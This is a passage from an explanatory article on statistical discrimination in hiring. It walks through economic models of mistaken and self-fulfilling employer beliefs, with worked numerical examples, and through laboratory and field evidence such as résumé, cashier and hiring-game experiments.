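Specialization breaks down if one skill is much more rewarding than the other, because both workers then want to learn it. If the skills cost the same to learn and the tasks come up equally often, specialization can last in this example only if the better-paid task pays at most about 17% more. The extension is therefore better at explaining why groups do different work for similar rewards than why one group holds much better-paid jobs. A larger pay gap is possible only if something offsets it, such as a higher cost of learning the better-paid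 skill.

When the tasks come up equally often, Echenique and Li find that the employer prefers specialization unless attention takes so little effort that both workers would learn both skills under equal treatment. This is because specialization gives the employer a usual choice for each task, so it needs to look only for exceptions instead of carefully comparing two workers with the same skills each time a task comes up.

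As evidence of stereotyped evaluation, they cite a 2020 study by Correll and colleagues, which examined managers' written reviews at a large American technology company and stressed the role of gender stereotypes in performance assessments. They also cite research finding that women receive shorter and vaguer feedback than men and have to meet higher standards. These findings fit the model, in which the disfavored worker usually has to be strictly better to win the promotion. But Coate and Loury's model also predicts a higher standard for one group, and neither finding shows that managers rely on stereotypes because they are short of attention.

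### Why competition matters

As we saw in the previous section, an employer that screens candidates separately almost always earns the most by treating identical groups alike. Its profit is the sum of what it earns from each candidate, so one candidate's investment is worth as much to it as another's.

When there is only one promotion, the employer gains less from the second worker's investment than from the first's. In the example with success rates of 60% and 80%, an employer with perfect information would find a productive worker to promote 84% of the time if neither worker invested, 92% if one did and 96% if both did. So if it is hard to motivate both workers, the employer doesn't lose much by motivating just one.

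This suggests that the model applies best to a promotion with a short list of candidates who are hard to compare. It seems less relevant to a firm filling hundreds of similar jobs, where hiring one good candidate does not require turning another away.

Some of the other assumptions matter less. When Echenique and Li allow the employer to promote nobody, it still favors the worker who invested unless the other is strictly more productive. They also let investing cost more for one worker than for the other. In the second example, the worker with the higher cost can still be the only one who invests in equilibrium, as long as that cost is no more than about 17% higher. So the employer can end up discouraging the worker who could acquire the skill more easily. If workers can choose at random whether to invest, there may be more equilibria, but these always involve unequal treatment except at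 the exact threshold.

The shape of the attention cost matters more. Favoring one worker saves the employer attention because learning about workers takes less attention when the employer already has a good idea of what it will find. Echenique and Li obtained similar results numerically with another cost of this kind, but the results change if the attention cost doesn't depend on the employer's prior beliefs (see the discussion of letting someone else gather the information). They also find that a quota requiring equal promotion rates would remove the discriminatory equilibrium (see the section on quotas).

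## Whether employers' experience corrects or entrenches the belief

In the equilibria described so far, employers are right about how many members of each group are qualified. But real employers learn mainly from the people they hire, and an employer with a low opinion of a group hires few of its members. So experience may never correct a belief that was wrong from the start.

Telling every employer the true share of qualified people in each group would change a mistaken belief but not a self-fulfilling one. If employers had underrated purple workers who were just as qualified as green ones, the hiring gap would close. In Coate and Loury's bad equilibrium, nothing would change, because employers' beliefs are already accurate.

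### Employers who stop hiring stop learning

An employer who has bad luck with a few purple workers may never discover that they were unrepresentative. Lepage (2020), in *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, builds a model around this possibility. Each employer hires one worker per period and knows how productive green workers are on average. Employers are less sure about purple workers, although their initial estimate is correct: the two groups are equally productive. They learn about purple workers only by hiring them, and they update their estimate sensibly:

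estimate = (n × initial estimate + total productivity of purple hires) / (n + number of purple hires)

Here *n* is the number of hires that the initial estimate counts for, which is two in Lepage's simulations. Suppose both groups average 100 in productivity. If an employer's first two purple hires produce 80 and 90, its estimate falls to 92.5. If another employer's first two produce 110 and 120, its estimate rises to 107.5. The second employer keeps hiring purple workers, and after 20 more who average 100, its estimate falls to about 101. The first employer switches to green workers, so its estimate stays at 92.5. An underestimate can therefore last forever, whereas further hiring corrects an overestimate.

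The unlucky employer is not being careless. It knows that another purple hire would teach it something, and it hires one as long as

value of the lesson + saving on wages ≥ expected loss of productivity

What an employer learns by hiring from an unfamiliar group is most valuable when it thinks the groups are about equally productive, because new evidence is then most likely to change whom it hires. After a run of bad hires from that group, the employer expects to lose more by hiring from it again, and the evidence is less valuable. Once the employer's estimate of the group's productivity falls below a certain cutoff, it does best to stop hiring from the group. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler who keeps losing on an unfamiliar machine eventually goes back to one with known odds, even though the unfamiliar machine may be just as good.

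In the long run, employers who keep hiring purple workers have accurate beliefs about them, and all other employers underrate them to varying degrees. If purple workers are a quarter of the workforce, a quarter of employers hire them and the other three quarters underrate them. That exact split follows from Lepage's assumption that every employer hires one worker and every worker finds a job.

Some employers' mistakes also lower the wages that others pay. For every purple worker to find a job, the purple wage must be low enough to attract the most reluctant employer the market needs. In each period some employers just above the cutoff have bad luck and drop out, so the wage must fall to attract replacements. It settles below what purple workers produce, even though most of the employers who hire them know their true worth. Becker's theory makes the same prediction, but in it the reluctant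 employers dislike purple workers rather than having had bad luck.

Aigner and Cain expected competition to eliminate employers' mistaken beliefs about workers. Lepage simulated a market in which 2% of employers leave in each period and those who underrate purple workers are up to twice as likely to leave. The wage gap persisted for all 1,000 periods, even when new employers arrived with correct estimates, because they too could have bad luck with the purple workers they hired. The gap disappears if employers turn over so quickly that newcomers can hire all the purple workers.

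In Lepage's model, the gap between the groups comes entirely from employers' mistaken beliefs. If employers learned the truth about purple workers, the gap would end, because the groups are equally productive throughout. The low opinion can last without coming true, because employers who hold it avoid hiring purple workers and so don't get the evidence that would correct it. Purple workers may have no reason to invest less in skills, since they end up with employers who judge them accurately. They might still invest less if their lower wages reduced what skills earn them.

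If employers also saw how purple workers performed elsewhere, those who had stopped hiring them would keep learning, though more slowly than those who hadn't. But sharing information doesn't fully solve the problem. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020), firms learn from shared records of past hires. Records of a minority are scarce at first, so firms can underestimate the group by chance. Even its best candidates then seldom look like the best person for a job, so firms keep hiring from the majority and the minority's records stay scarce. Each firm cares only about its own hire, so it has no reason to risk hiring a minority candidate for the benefit of later firms.

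Records of hires can also mislead people who forget that employers selected those workers. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020) gives the example of a group whose members more often get jobs through referrals. Referrals screen out weak candidates, so the group's employed members are more productive than the other group's, and an observer who treats them as typical will overrate the whole group. The same error would favor purple workers in our example of Coate and Loury's model, where about 69% of purple hires are qualified, compared with 20% of all purple candidates.

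### Jobs that reveal successes and jobs that reveal failures

Employers also learn about individual workers on the job. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, show that whether this undoes a small initial disadvantage depends on what the job reveals. In their basic model, an employer has one task and two workers, each of whom is either productive or not. The employer knows that the green worker is slightly more likely to be productive, and learns more only about the worker who does the task.

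Some jobs, such as sales or athletics, mainly reveal successes, because only productive workers have an occasional triumph. Others, such as flying an airliner or guarding a prison, mainly reveal failures, because only unproductive workers eventually make a serious mistake. In both kinds of job, the employer tries the green worker first. What happens next depends on how the employer interprets a period in which nothing remarkable happens.

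In a job that reveals successes, an uneventful period counts against the worker. The employer's opinion of the green worker gradually falls until it equals its opinion of the purple worker, and from then on it divides the task equally between them. If a productive worker has λ successes a year on average, the green worker's head start lasts

(1/λ) · ln(green worker's odds of being productive / purple worker's odds)

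years. Suppose that the green worker is productive with probability 51% and the purple worker with probability 50%, and that productive workers have one success a year. The head start then lasts 15 days, and the green worker has only a 2% chance of securing the job in that time.

In a job that reveals failures, an uneventful period counts in the worker's favor. After a year without a failure, the probability that the green worker is productive has risen from 51% to 74%, so the employer has even less reason to try the purple worker. The purple worker gets a chance only if the green worker is unproductive, and even then has to wait for a failure. If both workers are almost equally likely to be productive, with probability *p*, the purple worker's expected lifetime earnings as a share of the green worker's are about

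(1 − p) · λ/(λ + r)

where λ is now the number of failures an unproductive worker has per year and *r* is the rate at which workers discount future income. With *p* at 50%, one failure a year and a discount rate of 5%, the purple worker can expect 48% of what the green worker earns. Faster learning would barely help. Even if failures came to light at once, the purple worker would never replace a productive green worker, and the share would rise only to 50%.

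The table gives the difference in expected earnings for the same rates, with the value of holding the job for an entire career set at 1. The purple worker has a 50% chance of being productive.

| Probability that the green worker is productive | Gap if the job reveals successes | Gap if the job reveals failures |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.022 | 0.289 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 0.276 |

As the workers become more alike, the gap vanishes in jobs that reveal successes but not in the other kind. This contrast holds only when the workers are nearly alike. In one of the paper's examples, where the probabilities are two thirds and one third, the gap is slightly larger in the job that reveals successes (0.62) than in the other (0.60). The August 2026 version of the paper says more cautiously that early discrimination "can be self-corrected" in jobs that reveal successes.

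The disadvantage comes from a shortage of jobs, and in a larger market it grows as jobs become scarcer. Purple workers can't overcome it by offering to work for less, because green workers will do the same. When Bardhi and colleagues let workers pay for the chance to prove themselves, competition drives wages down to the lowest permitted level and employers still try green workers first.

They suggest that this could explain why racial wage gaps are larger in low-skill occupations, if those are mostly jobs that reveal failures. The explanation depends heavily on that assumption, but two of their own examples of jobs that reveal failures, surgeon and airline pilot, require a great deal of skill.

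In the basic model, the gap persists even though the employer's beliefs are accurate. But Bardhi and colleagues also consider an employer who wrongly thinks that purple workers are slightly less likely to be productive, and this small error produces the same large gap. Correcting the error before anyone started work would remove the employer's reason to try the green worker first, but correcting it a year later would be too late to help the purple worker. If both workers began with a 50% chance of being productive, a green worker who has gone a year without failing now has a 73% chance, so the employer has good reason to prefer that worker even after learning that the groups are equal.

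### What investment adds

In another version of the model, workers who start out unproductive can invest in a chance to become productive before their careers begin. In jobs that reveal failures, this makes the inequality worse. The worker the employer will try first has a strong reason to invest, because by becoming productive they can expect to keep the job for good. The other worker has less reason to invest, because they may never get the chance to use the skill.

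Suppose that half of each group is productive from the start. The rest can pay for a 50% chance of becoming productive, at a cost distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, where 1 is again the value of holding the job for an entire career. With the same rates as before, about 48% of the unproductive green workers invest, compared with 17% of the purple ones. After subtracting the cost of investing, purple workers can expect 34% of what green workers get, down from 48% without the opportunity to invest.

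The employer's preference for green workers is now self-fulfilling. Green workers are more likely to be productive once they have invested (62% compared with 54%), so telling the employer the truth would change nothing. The groups could also swap places, because whichever worker expects to go first invests more. Equal treatment is possible only if the employer chooses the first worker at random with exactly the right probabilities, and Bardhi and colleagues doubt that a real employer could do this credibly.

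In jobs that reveal successes, nearly identical groups can almost always settle on nearly equal investment, at least if high investment costs are as common as low ones or more common. But this is the most equal of the possible outcomes, and unequal expectations may still lead to unequal investment. Employers may also prefer jobs that reveal failures. If failures show quickly and investment usually makes workers productive, an employer earns more in these jobs because the worker it tries first is almost certain to be productive.

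### When employers explain the evidence wrongly

More evidence would eventually correct the employers in Lepage's model, but not those in Echenique and Li's *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), because they never consider the true explanation of what they see. In this model, a worker's result is the sum of ability, luck and the contribution of effort. Employers have a mistaken belief about a group's average ability that no result can change, but they keep learning how much the group's effort contributes.

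If employers underrate purple workers' ability, purple workers do better than expected, and employers conclude that effort must be unusually productive for them. Echenique and Li's example is the stereotype that girls lack raw talent for mathematics, which leads teachers to attribute a girl's good results to diligence. An evaluator who thinks effort is productive has more reason to encourage it. Closer assessment encourages effort because it makes results less random, so they count for more in the labor market. Purple workers are therefore assessed more closely and work harder. If employers overrate green workers' ability, disappointing results make green workers' effort look unproductive, so evaluators assess them less closely and they work less.

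We can see the size of these effects in a simple case of the model. Let the true productivity of effort be 1 in both groups, and let *e* be what employers believe it to be. Suppose that the evaluator's best choice of assessment intensity is *h* = *e*/2, and that workers respond with effort equal to *h*. Employers' beliefs fit the average result when

error about ability + h · e = h

The left side is what employers expect, compared with a worker's true ability, and the right side is what effort really contributes. Suppose employers underrate purple workers' ability by 0.12 and overrate green workers' by the same amount.

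| | Accurate beliefs | Purple | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed productivity of effort | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Assessment intensity, and actual effort | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pay if the market values only ability | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pay if it also values half of what effort contributes | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| The same pay minus the cost of effort | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.165 |

Pay is measured relative to true average ability, and the cost of effort is half the square of effort. Purple workers put in twice as much effort as equally able green workers. If the market values only ability, purple workers still earn less. If it also values effort, they earn slightly more but are worse off, because the cost of their extra effort exceeds their extra pay. Echenique and Li warn that a shrinking pay gap may hide a stereotype that has become more firmly established.

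Employers in this example see exactly the average results they expect, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. Even an experiment might not correct their belief. If the evaluator reduced assessment intensity for purple workers to 0.5, those workers' average result would be 0.02 higher than expected. Employers would explain this by raising their estimate of purple effort from 1.2 to 1.24, because they have ruled out changing their view of ability.

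Overrating a group can reduce its effort more than underrating it. If employers' estimate of green workers' effort fell below 0.4, evaluators would assess them so loosely that only an even lower estimate could explain the results. The estimate would then keep falling to the lowest value employers considered possible, and green workers would make very little effort.

If employers learned the truth about ability, both groups would end up in the first column of the table. So the belief is mistaken rather than self-fulfilling, even though it causes a real difference in effort. The underrated group tries harder, which is the reverse of Coate and Loury's result. This result depends on the assumption that employers will revise their view of effort but never their view of ability. Employers who thought effort was wasted on purple workers would have no reason to encourage it.

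### Mistaken beliefs combined with poor information

Employers may underrate a group and also know little about its individual members. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, study how these two problems interact when skills are fixed and each worker's pay equals what firms expect that worker to produce. Better information about individuals helps firms put people in the right jobs, which never lowers a group's average pay. It also makes firms rely less on their prior opinion of the group, which generally raises average pay for a group they underrate and lowers it for one they overrate.

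Suppose that half of each group is skilled and that firms have two jobs. A skilled worker produces 1 in the first job and 0.75 in the second, while an unskilled worker produces 0 and 0.25. Firms know which green workers are skilled and give each the right job, so green workers earn 0.625 on average. Firms can't tell which purple workers are skilled and think that only a quarter are, so they put all of them in the second job and pay them 0.375. If firms learned that half of purple workers were skilled, purple pay would rise to 0.5. Half of the pay gap is therefore due to the mistaken belief, and the other half would remain because firms still couldn't tell which purple workers were skilled.

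When a gap between groups comes from mistaken beliefs, perfect information about everyone closes it, but a smaller improvement in information can widen it. In another of the paper's examples, half of each group is skilled, but firms believe that three quarters of green workers and one quarter of purple workers are. A skilled worker produces 1 in a simple job and 4 in a demanding one. An unskilled worker produces nothing in the simple job and does damage worth 4 in the demanding one. Everyone takes the same test.

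| How often the test is right | Average green pay | Average purple pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

When the test's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, firms become more confident in green workers who pass, and these workers are in the demanding job, where that confidence is valuable. Firms also become more confident in purple workers who pass, but not enough to give them that job. Firms start to promote them only when accuracy rises above 80%, and the gap then narrows quickly.

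Since both groups take the same test, the whole gap in this example would disappear if firms knew the true shares. It is less clear why they wouldn't find out, since with a worthless test they put every green worker in the demanding job and pay each 2, although green workers produce nothing on average. The model describes the effects of a mistaken belief better than it explains how one could last, because it assumes that all firms share the same misperception and doesn't let them learn from their losses.

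### Telling mistaken and self-fulfilling beliefs apart

Researchers can look at candidates who only just met the hiring standard, since they usually can't correct every employer's beliefs and observe the result. In our example of Coate and Loury's model, these candidates have an even chance of being qualified in both groups if employers are right about each group. But if employers set the purple standard at 0.8 when 60% of purple candidates are qualified, a purple candidate who only just meets it has an 86% chance of being qualified, which means employers are turning away people worth hiring.

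An employer who disliked purple workers would also hold them to too high a standard, so this comparison can't distinguish mistaken beliefs from prejudice. Lepage argues that when productivity can't explain part of a gap, researchers have often attributed that part to prejudice, though mistaken beliefs could explain it just as well. Giving employers accurate information about the group is one way to tell the two apart, since it should change the behavior of mistaken employers but not prejudiced ones.

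The timing of such a test matters because a mistaken belief can soon become true. Once employers' low expectations have discouraged a generation from investing in skills, accurate information would confirm a belief that was originally wrong.

It also matters whether employers learn about a whole group or only about its job-seekers. In Cavounidis and Lang's model in *Discrimination and Worker Evaluation*, firms monitor Black workers and fire those who seem unproductive, but keep white workers without monitoring them. The fired workers look for new jobs, which lowers the average productivity of Black job-seekers and gives firms a reason to keep monitoring. If each group has 100 new job-seekers, 80 of them productive, and 20 unproductive Black workers who were fired are also looking for work, then 67% of Black job-seekers are productive, compared with 80% of white ones. Firms that learned the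 two groups were equally productive overall would still be right to expect less of a Black applicant. Cavounidis and Lang find that this can continue even if Black workers are more productive overall.

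## What experiments and field studies show

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of the feedback loop between employers' beliefs and candidates' skills separately. An experiment can show how employers examine applicants, for example, but rarely lasts long enough to show whether later applicants acquire fewer skills as a result.

### Do employers look less closely at some groups?

Economists often measure discrimination by sending employers identical résumés under different names. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* describes the best-known study of this kind, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names than with white-sounding ones. But when an employer doesn't call back, researchers can't tell whether the employer read the résumé and judged it harshly or barely read it.

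In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues emailed replies to job advertisements in two countries and to advertisements for rental apartments, using either majority names or the names of negatively stereotyped minorities. They recorded how much information about applicants the employers and landlords looked at before deciding. Employers put less effort into inspecting the résumés of applicants with minority names, but landlords gathered more information about minority applicants than about majority ones.

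The theory of attention predicts this reversal because employers reject most applicants, while landlords are much less selective. A general reluctance to deal with minorities would more likely reduce reading in both markets. Employers and landlords differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the 2014 version of *Attention Discrimination*, employers also read less when the applicant was unemployed. They seem to lose interest whenever the first thing they learn about an applicant is unfavorable, whether or not it concerns ethnicity. But the experiments don't show why employers think less of minority applicants. An employer who dislikes a group expects to gain less from hiring its members, and so has the same reason to stop reading as one who thinks few of them are qualified.

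The researchers made up the applicants, so they couldn't observe whether real minority applicants would respond to discrimination by investing less in skills, though such applicants would have a reason to. Suppose employers open 60% of résumés from majority applicants and 40% of those from minority applicants, and a certificate raises an applicant's chance of an interview by 20 percentage points if the employer opens the résumé. Overall, the certificate then raises a majority applicant's chance by 12 points and a minority applicant's by 8, even if employers judge every résumé they open by the same standard.

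### Choosing information and using it

Evaluators may also interpret the same information differently for different groups. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* separates how evaluators interpret information from how much of it they choose to get. The researchers first gave online participants a short math and science test and set a cutoff score. Other participants, acting as evaluators, saw a brief profile of each candidate, including gender, and earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the candidate had scored above the cutoff. Some evaluators could buy up to five imperfect signals about each candidate for 5 cents each, while others had to look at all five.

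Evaluators who could choose how much information to buy bought too little. They bought none in nearly a quarter of cases, and the median was two pieces, although someone who weighed the evidence correctly would always have bought at least three. They misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% among evaluators who saw everything. If these mistakes had been equally common for candidates above and below the bar, being above it would have raised a candidate's chance of passing by 68 percentage points when evaluators saw everything, but by only 50 when they chose how much to buy. Evaluators' reluctance to buy information can therefore reduce the return to skills by about a quarter, even without any difference between groups.

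The experiment also varied how men and women compared. In some pools of candidates, 60% of one gender and 40% of the other were above the bar. In others, both genders had 60% or both had 40%. Evaluators knew these figures. Overall, they treated men and women alike, but they exaggerated the differences between unequal groups. The 2024 version of *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* gives the percentages for evaluators who bought their own information:

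| Share of candidate's gender above the bar | Share of other gender above the bar | Candidates whom evaluators passed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 40% | 40% | 46% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

The candidates in the first two rows were equally likely to be above the bar, as were those in the last two. Evaluators who bought no signals, and so saw nothing that could correct them, had the most biased first impressions. Seeing all five signals didn't fully remove the bias. After a bad signal, evaluators stayed more hopeful about a candidate from a 60% group if the other group was weaker. A good signal raised their opinion of a candidate from a 40% group less if the other group was stronger.

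In Coate and Loury's model, employers' opinion of purple candidates doesn't depend on how green candidates perform. If real evaluators compare the two groups, an improvement among green candidates could make purple candidates look worse even though their record hasn't changed.

Unlike the study by Bartoš and colleagues, the experiment doesn't test whether employers neglect weaker groups. Evaluators had no good reason to examine one group less, because they earned the same bonus for any correct judgment, and a candidate with a 40% chance of being above the bar is just as uncertain as one with a 60% chance.

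### Do low expectations reduce performance?

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. About 28% of the cashiers had North African or Sub-Saharan African names. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts without asking for their preferences, so they worked under different managers on different days for reasons unrelated to their performance.

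The managers took an implicit association test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Managers counted as biased if they sorted faster when North African names, rather than French names, shared a side of the screen with words for bad employees. About two thirds of them showed moderate to severe bias.

Biased managers might be worse managers in general, so Glover and colleagues measured how much minority cashiers' performance changed under a more biased manager and subtracted the change for majority cashiers. The table shows this difference for a manager whose bias was one standard deviation higher.

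| | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Days absent | 1.6% | 1 percentage point more |
| Time at work, relative to schedule | About as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | 1.2 more |

Cashiers were paid only for the time they worked, and Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers would have earned 2.5% more without managers' bias. The true effects may be nearly twice as large as the measured ones, because the association test of bias gives the same person quite different scores on different occasions.

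In a survey of former cashiers, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers. Biased managers were also less likely to assign them to cleaning, the least pleasant task. Minority cashiers were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a more biased manager. All cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interact less with minority cashiers, who then make less effort.

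The numbers support this only loosely. Multiplying the 1.5-percentage-point difference in remembering a manager by 1.5 items per minute gives about 0.02 items per minute, less than a tenth of the effect on scanning. But whether someone remembers a manager more than a year later is a crude measure of how often the two spoke, so the real contribution could be much larger.

The study is strong evidence that a manager's attitude can affect how well people work. Its results are also the opposite of the pattern in Echenique and Li's model of mistaken learning, where evaluators assess an underrated group more closely and its members work harder. In these stores, managers with a lower opinion of minority workers seem to have given them less attention, and the workers did less.

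However, Glover and colleagues measured daily effort rather than investment in skills. They compared the same cashiers on different days, when their skills were the same, so they couldn't have detected an effect on skills. They also had no data on which cashiers received a longer contract, so they couldn't tell whether working under biased managers harmed any cashier's career.

The firm may have set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants to make up for their lower performance under biased managers. Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well overall, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority ones.

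This evidence is weaker. Days with unbiased managers made up only about a ninth of the data, and minority cashiers may have saved their effort for those days. Average performance is also an unreliable measure of hiring standards. In our example of Coate and Loury's model, employers held purple workers to a standard twice as high as the one for green workers, yet the purple workers they hired performed worse on average.

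### Can identical groups drift apart?

In a laboratory, researchers can ensure that groups start out identical. Both Fryer and colleagues and de Haan and colleagues found that lasting discrimination rarely develops between such groups in the standard hiring game. De Haan and colleagues suspected that this was because candidates in the game don't compete for the same vacancy, as they do in most labor markets.

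In one experiment, 144 students played for 50 rounds as employers, green workers or purple workers. In each round, workers drew a cost of investing between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to pay it. Investing raised the chance of a high test result from one quarter to three quarters, and getting the job was worth 150 points. In one version, each employer met a single worker. In the other, each employer met one green worker and one purple worker and could hire only one.

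Without competition, employers can hire every worker with a high result. Investing is then worth half of 150, or 75 points, so three quarters of workers invest, whatever their color. With competition, an employer who treats workers equally must toss a coin when both have high results, and about 55% of each color invest.

Even a slight difference in beliefs can upset this balance. If employers come to think that green workers are slightly more likely to have invested, they will choose the green worker whenever both results are high. The return on investing then rises to 75 points for green workers and falls to about 28 for purple workers, so only 28% of purple workers invest. A purple worker with a high result then has a 54% chance of being qualified. Given the payoffs in the game, employers need a chance of at least 60%, so they stop hiring purple workers.

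The table shows what the students did.

| | No competition: disfavored color | No competition: favored color | Competition: disfavored color | Competition: favored color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who invested | 71% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Hired after a high result | 96% | 99% | 52% | 78% |
| Hired when both workers had high results | – | – | 26% | 66% |

De Haan and colleagues decided afterward which color to call disfavored, based mainly on which one employers had hired less often after high results. This made some gap likely even by chance. But the gap in hiring after a high result was 26 percentage points with competition and only 3 without it. In five of the six groups of students who played with competition, the color that was ahead by about round 10 stayed ahead until the end.

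The effect on investment was much smaller. About half of the disfavored workers still invested, although the simplest version of the theory predicts that they would stop. One reason is that 42% of employers ignored color when both workers had high results, even though they earned about 10% less than they could have in those cases. The other employers usually hired a disfavored worker who had the better result.

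When de Haan and colleagues added color-blind employers to their model, it predicted that 40% of disfavored workers and 68% of favored ones would invest. In the second half of the experiment, 52% of disfavored workers and 61% of favored ones invested, a gap about a third of the predicted size. The experiment is good evidence that competition can turn a small accident into unequal treatment, but it suggests that workers are harder to discourage than the model predicts.

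As evidence from outside the laboratory, de Haan and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Azmat, Güell and Manning that compared unemployment in rich countries. Spain, Greece and Italy had the highest unemployment and also the largest gaps between women's and men's unemployment rates, at about 12, 10 and 7 percentage points. This fits the idea that discrimination grows when jobs are scarce, but these countries differ from the others in many other ways.

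### Does an old disadvantage persist?

Experimenters can also start the loop by giving one group a temporary disadvantage, as in our example where purple children had worse schools for a generation. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) did this with 268 participants in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*. For ten rounds, investing cost purple workers so much that they were better off not investing, whatever firms did. For the next ten rounds, it cost both colors the same. Firms saw each worker's color and the past record of each color, but no test result.

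| | Green workers who invested | Purple workers who invested | Green workers hired | Purple workers hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple workers have higher costs | 88–92% | 5–14% | 84–91% | 10–17% |
| Costs are equal | 83–89% | 50–75% | 83–90% | 52–63% |

The ranges cover three sets of sessions, which differed only in the hiring subsidies that came later. (The next section covers experiments with such policies.)

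After costs became equal, investing paid off only for workers with at least a two-thirds chance of getting the job. Firms hired purple workers less often than that, so many of these workers were right not to invest. Hiring paid off for firms only if they were at least two-thirds sure that the worker had invested. In two of the three sets, purple workers invested 50% and 58% of the time, so firms also had good reason to be wary. In the third, they invested 75% of the time, and firms would have earned more by hiring more of them.

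This is some of the clearest evidence that a disadvantage can outlast its cause. But most of the gap in investment closed quickly, falling from about 80 percentage points to between 8 and 36. The smallest remaining gap was not statistically significant. After their costs fell, only 12% of purple workers never invested. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the rest of the gap would have closed.

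### Expecting discrimination that isn't there

Workers may also hold back from investing in skills because they think employers are prejudiced, as in Craig and Fryer's model. In an earlier survey, O'Leary found that Americans overestimate how much discrimination comes from prejudice. In *(Mis)anticipated discrimination*, O'Leary (2025) planned an experiment to test whether workers mistake statistical discrimination for prejudice.

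In the experiment, each participant receives a productivity value. They can keep a bonus equal to that value, or give it up and apply for one of three jobs that pay 90 tokens. A robot chooses among the applicants by estimating each one's productivity from past results, the applicant's color and a noisy signal. Participants know only that the robot either works this way or is prejudiced against green applicants.

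If green and purple participants are equally willing to apply, about 44% of each group will apply, and the robot has no reason to favor either. But if green participants expect to be rejected, those with a good bonus to fall back on don't apply. Only the least productive 27% of green participants then apply, compared with 54% of purple participants, so the robot has good reason to prefer purple applicants. Green participants see the robot hire mostly purple workers, as a prejudiced robot would, so they may never realize that their own reluctance to apply contributed to this.

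O'Leary wrote the plan three days before the first session, so it contains hypotheses but no findings. Players in this game choose whether to apply, a decision people can change much faster than their skills. Even clear results would therefore not show how strongly expected prejudice affects training or education.

### Do employers revise their beliefs?

In most of the models, employers who receive accurate information about a group believe it. Rackstraw (2022), in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market*, tested this by informing employers about the productivity of Black and White workers. The employers' responses depended on their implicit biases. According to *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Rackstraw's employers gave more weight to information that fit the stereotype.

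This finding makes it harder to distinguish mistaken employers from prejudiced ones by giving them accurate information. If bias makes people resist the information, an employer who doesn't respond to it could still be acting on a false belief.

Employers can also be slow to learn without being biased. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* cites experiments by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in which employers who reacted too little to information about individuals discriminated more against disadvantaged groups. Reacting too little makes the candidate's group matter more, as a noisy test does in Phelps's theory.

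The same paper also mentions evidence from real workplaces. A 2017 study by Sarsons found that after a patient had a bad outcome, referrals to female surgeons fell more than referrals to male surgeons. Doctors apparently treated the same event as stronger evidence against a woman. In theory, this could make it harder for women to recover from bad luck of the kind in Lepage's model.

In every round, Dianat and colleagues asked firms how likely it was that the worker had invested. Firms' hiring decisions matched their answers, but their beliefs changed more slowly than workers' behavior did. The design may have contributed to this, because participants saw each color's average investment rate over all previous rounds. In one set of sessions, purple workers invested 7% of the time in the first ten rounds and 50% in the next ten. After those twenty rounds, the displayed average would have been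 only about 28%. Real employers who rely on long records would face the same problem, but those who watch recent applicants might learn faster.

### Why the whole loop is so hard to observe

No study has yet shown the entire loop in one real labor market: employers' low expectations change how they treat a group, its members acquire fewer skills as a result, and the lower skills keep expectations low. Laboratory games include all of these steps, but the "skill" in them is something a student buys with points in a few seconds.

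More fundamentally, data from real markets may not distinguish a group caught in a self-fulfilling equilibrium from one with higher investment costs. In our example of Coate and Loury's model, the purple candidates in the middle had an investment cost of 0.4. If their cost were instead 0.55, they would not invest under any standard.

| | Low expectations keep purple candidates from investing | High costs keep purple candidates from investing |
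|---|---|---|
| Cost for the middle 40% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Purple candidates who are qualified | 20% | 20% |
| Hiring standard | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Purple candidates hired | 10% | 10% |
| Purple hires who are qualified | 69% | 69% |
| Qualified share if all employers lowered the standard to 0.4 | 60% | 20% |

Even perfect hiring records would look the same in both cases. Lowering hiring standards would end the inequality in the first case, but in the second it would only lead employers to hire more unqualified people. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to know how much money and effort people need to acquire skills, or how they would respond to treatment they have never received.

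Standard statistical methods can understate discrimination. Researchers often divide a pay gap into a part that differences in skills explain and a remainder that may be due to discrimination. Suppose one group earns $10,000 less than another, and $6,000 of the gap disappears when we compare people with equal skills. This leaves a remainder of $4,000. But as de Haan and colleagues point out, discrimination may also have caused the difference in skills, so it could be responsible for the whole $10,000. It could also be responsible for much less, if the skill gap has other causes.

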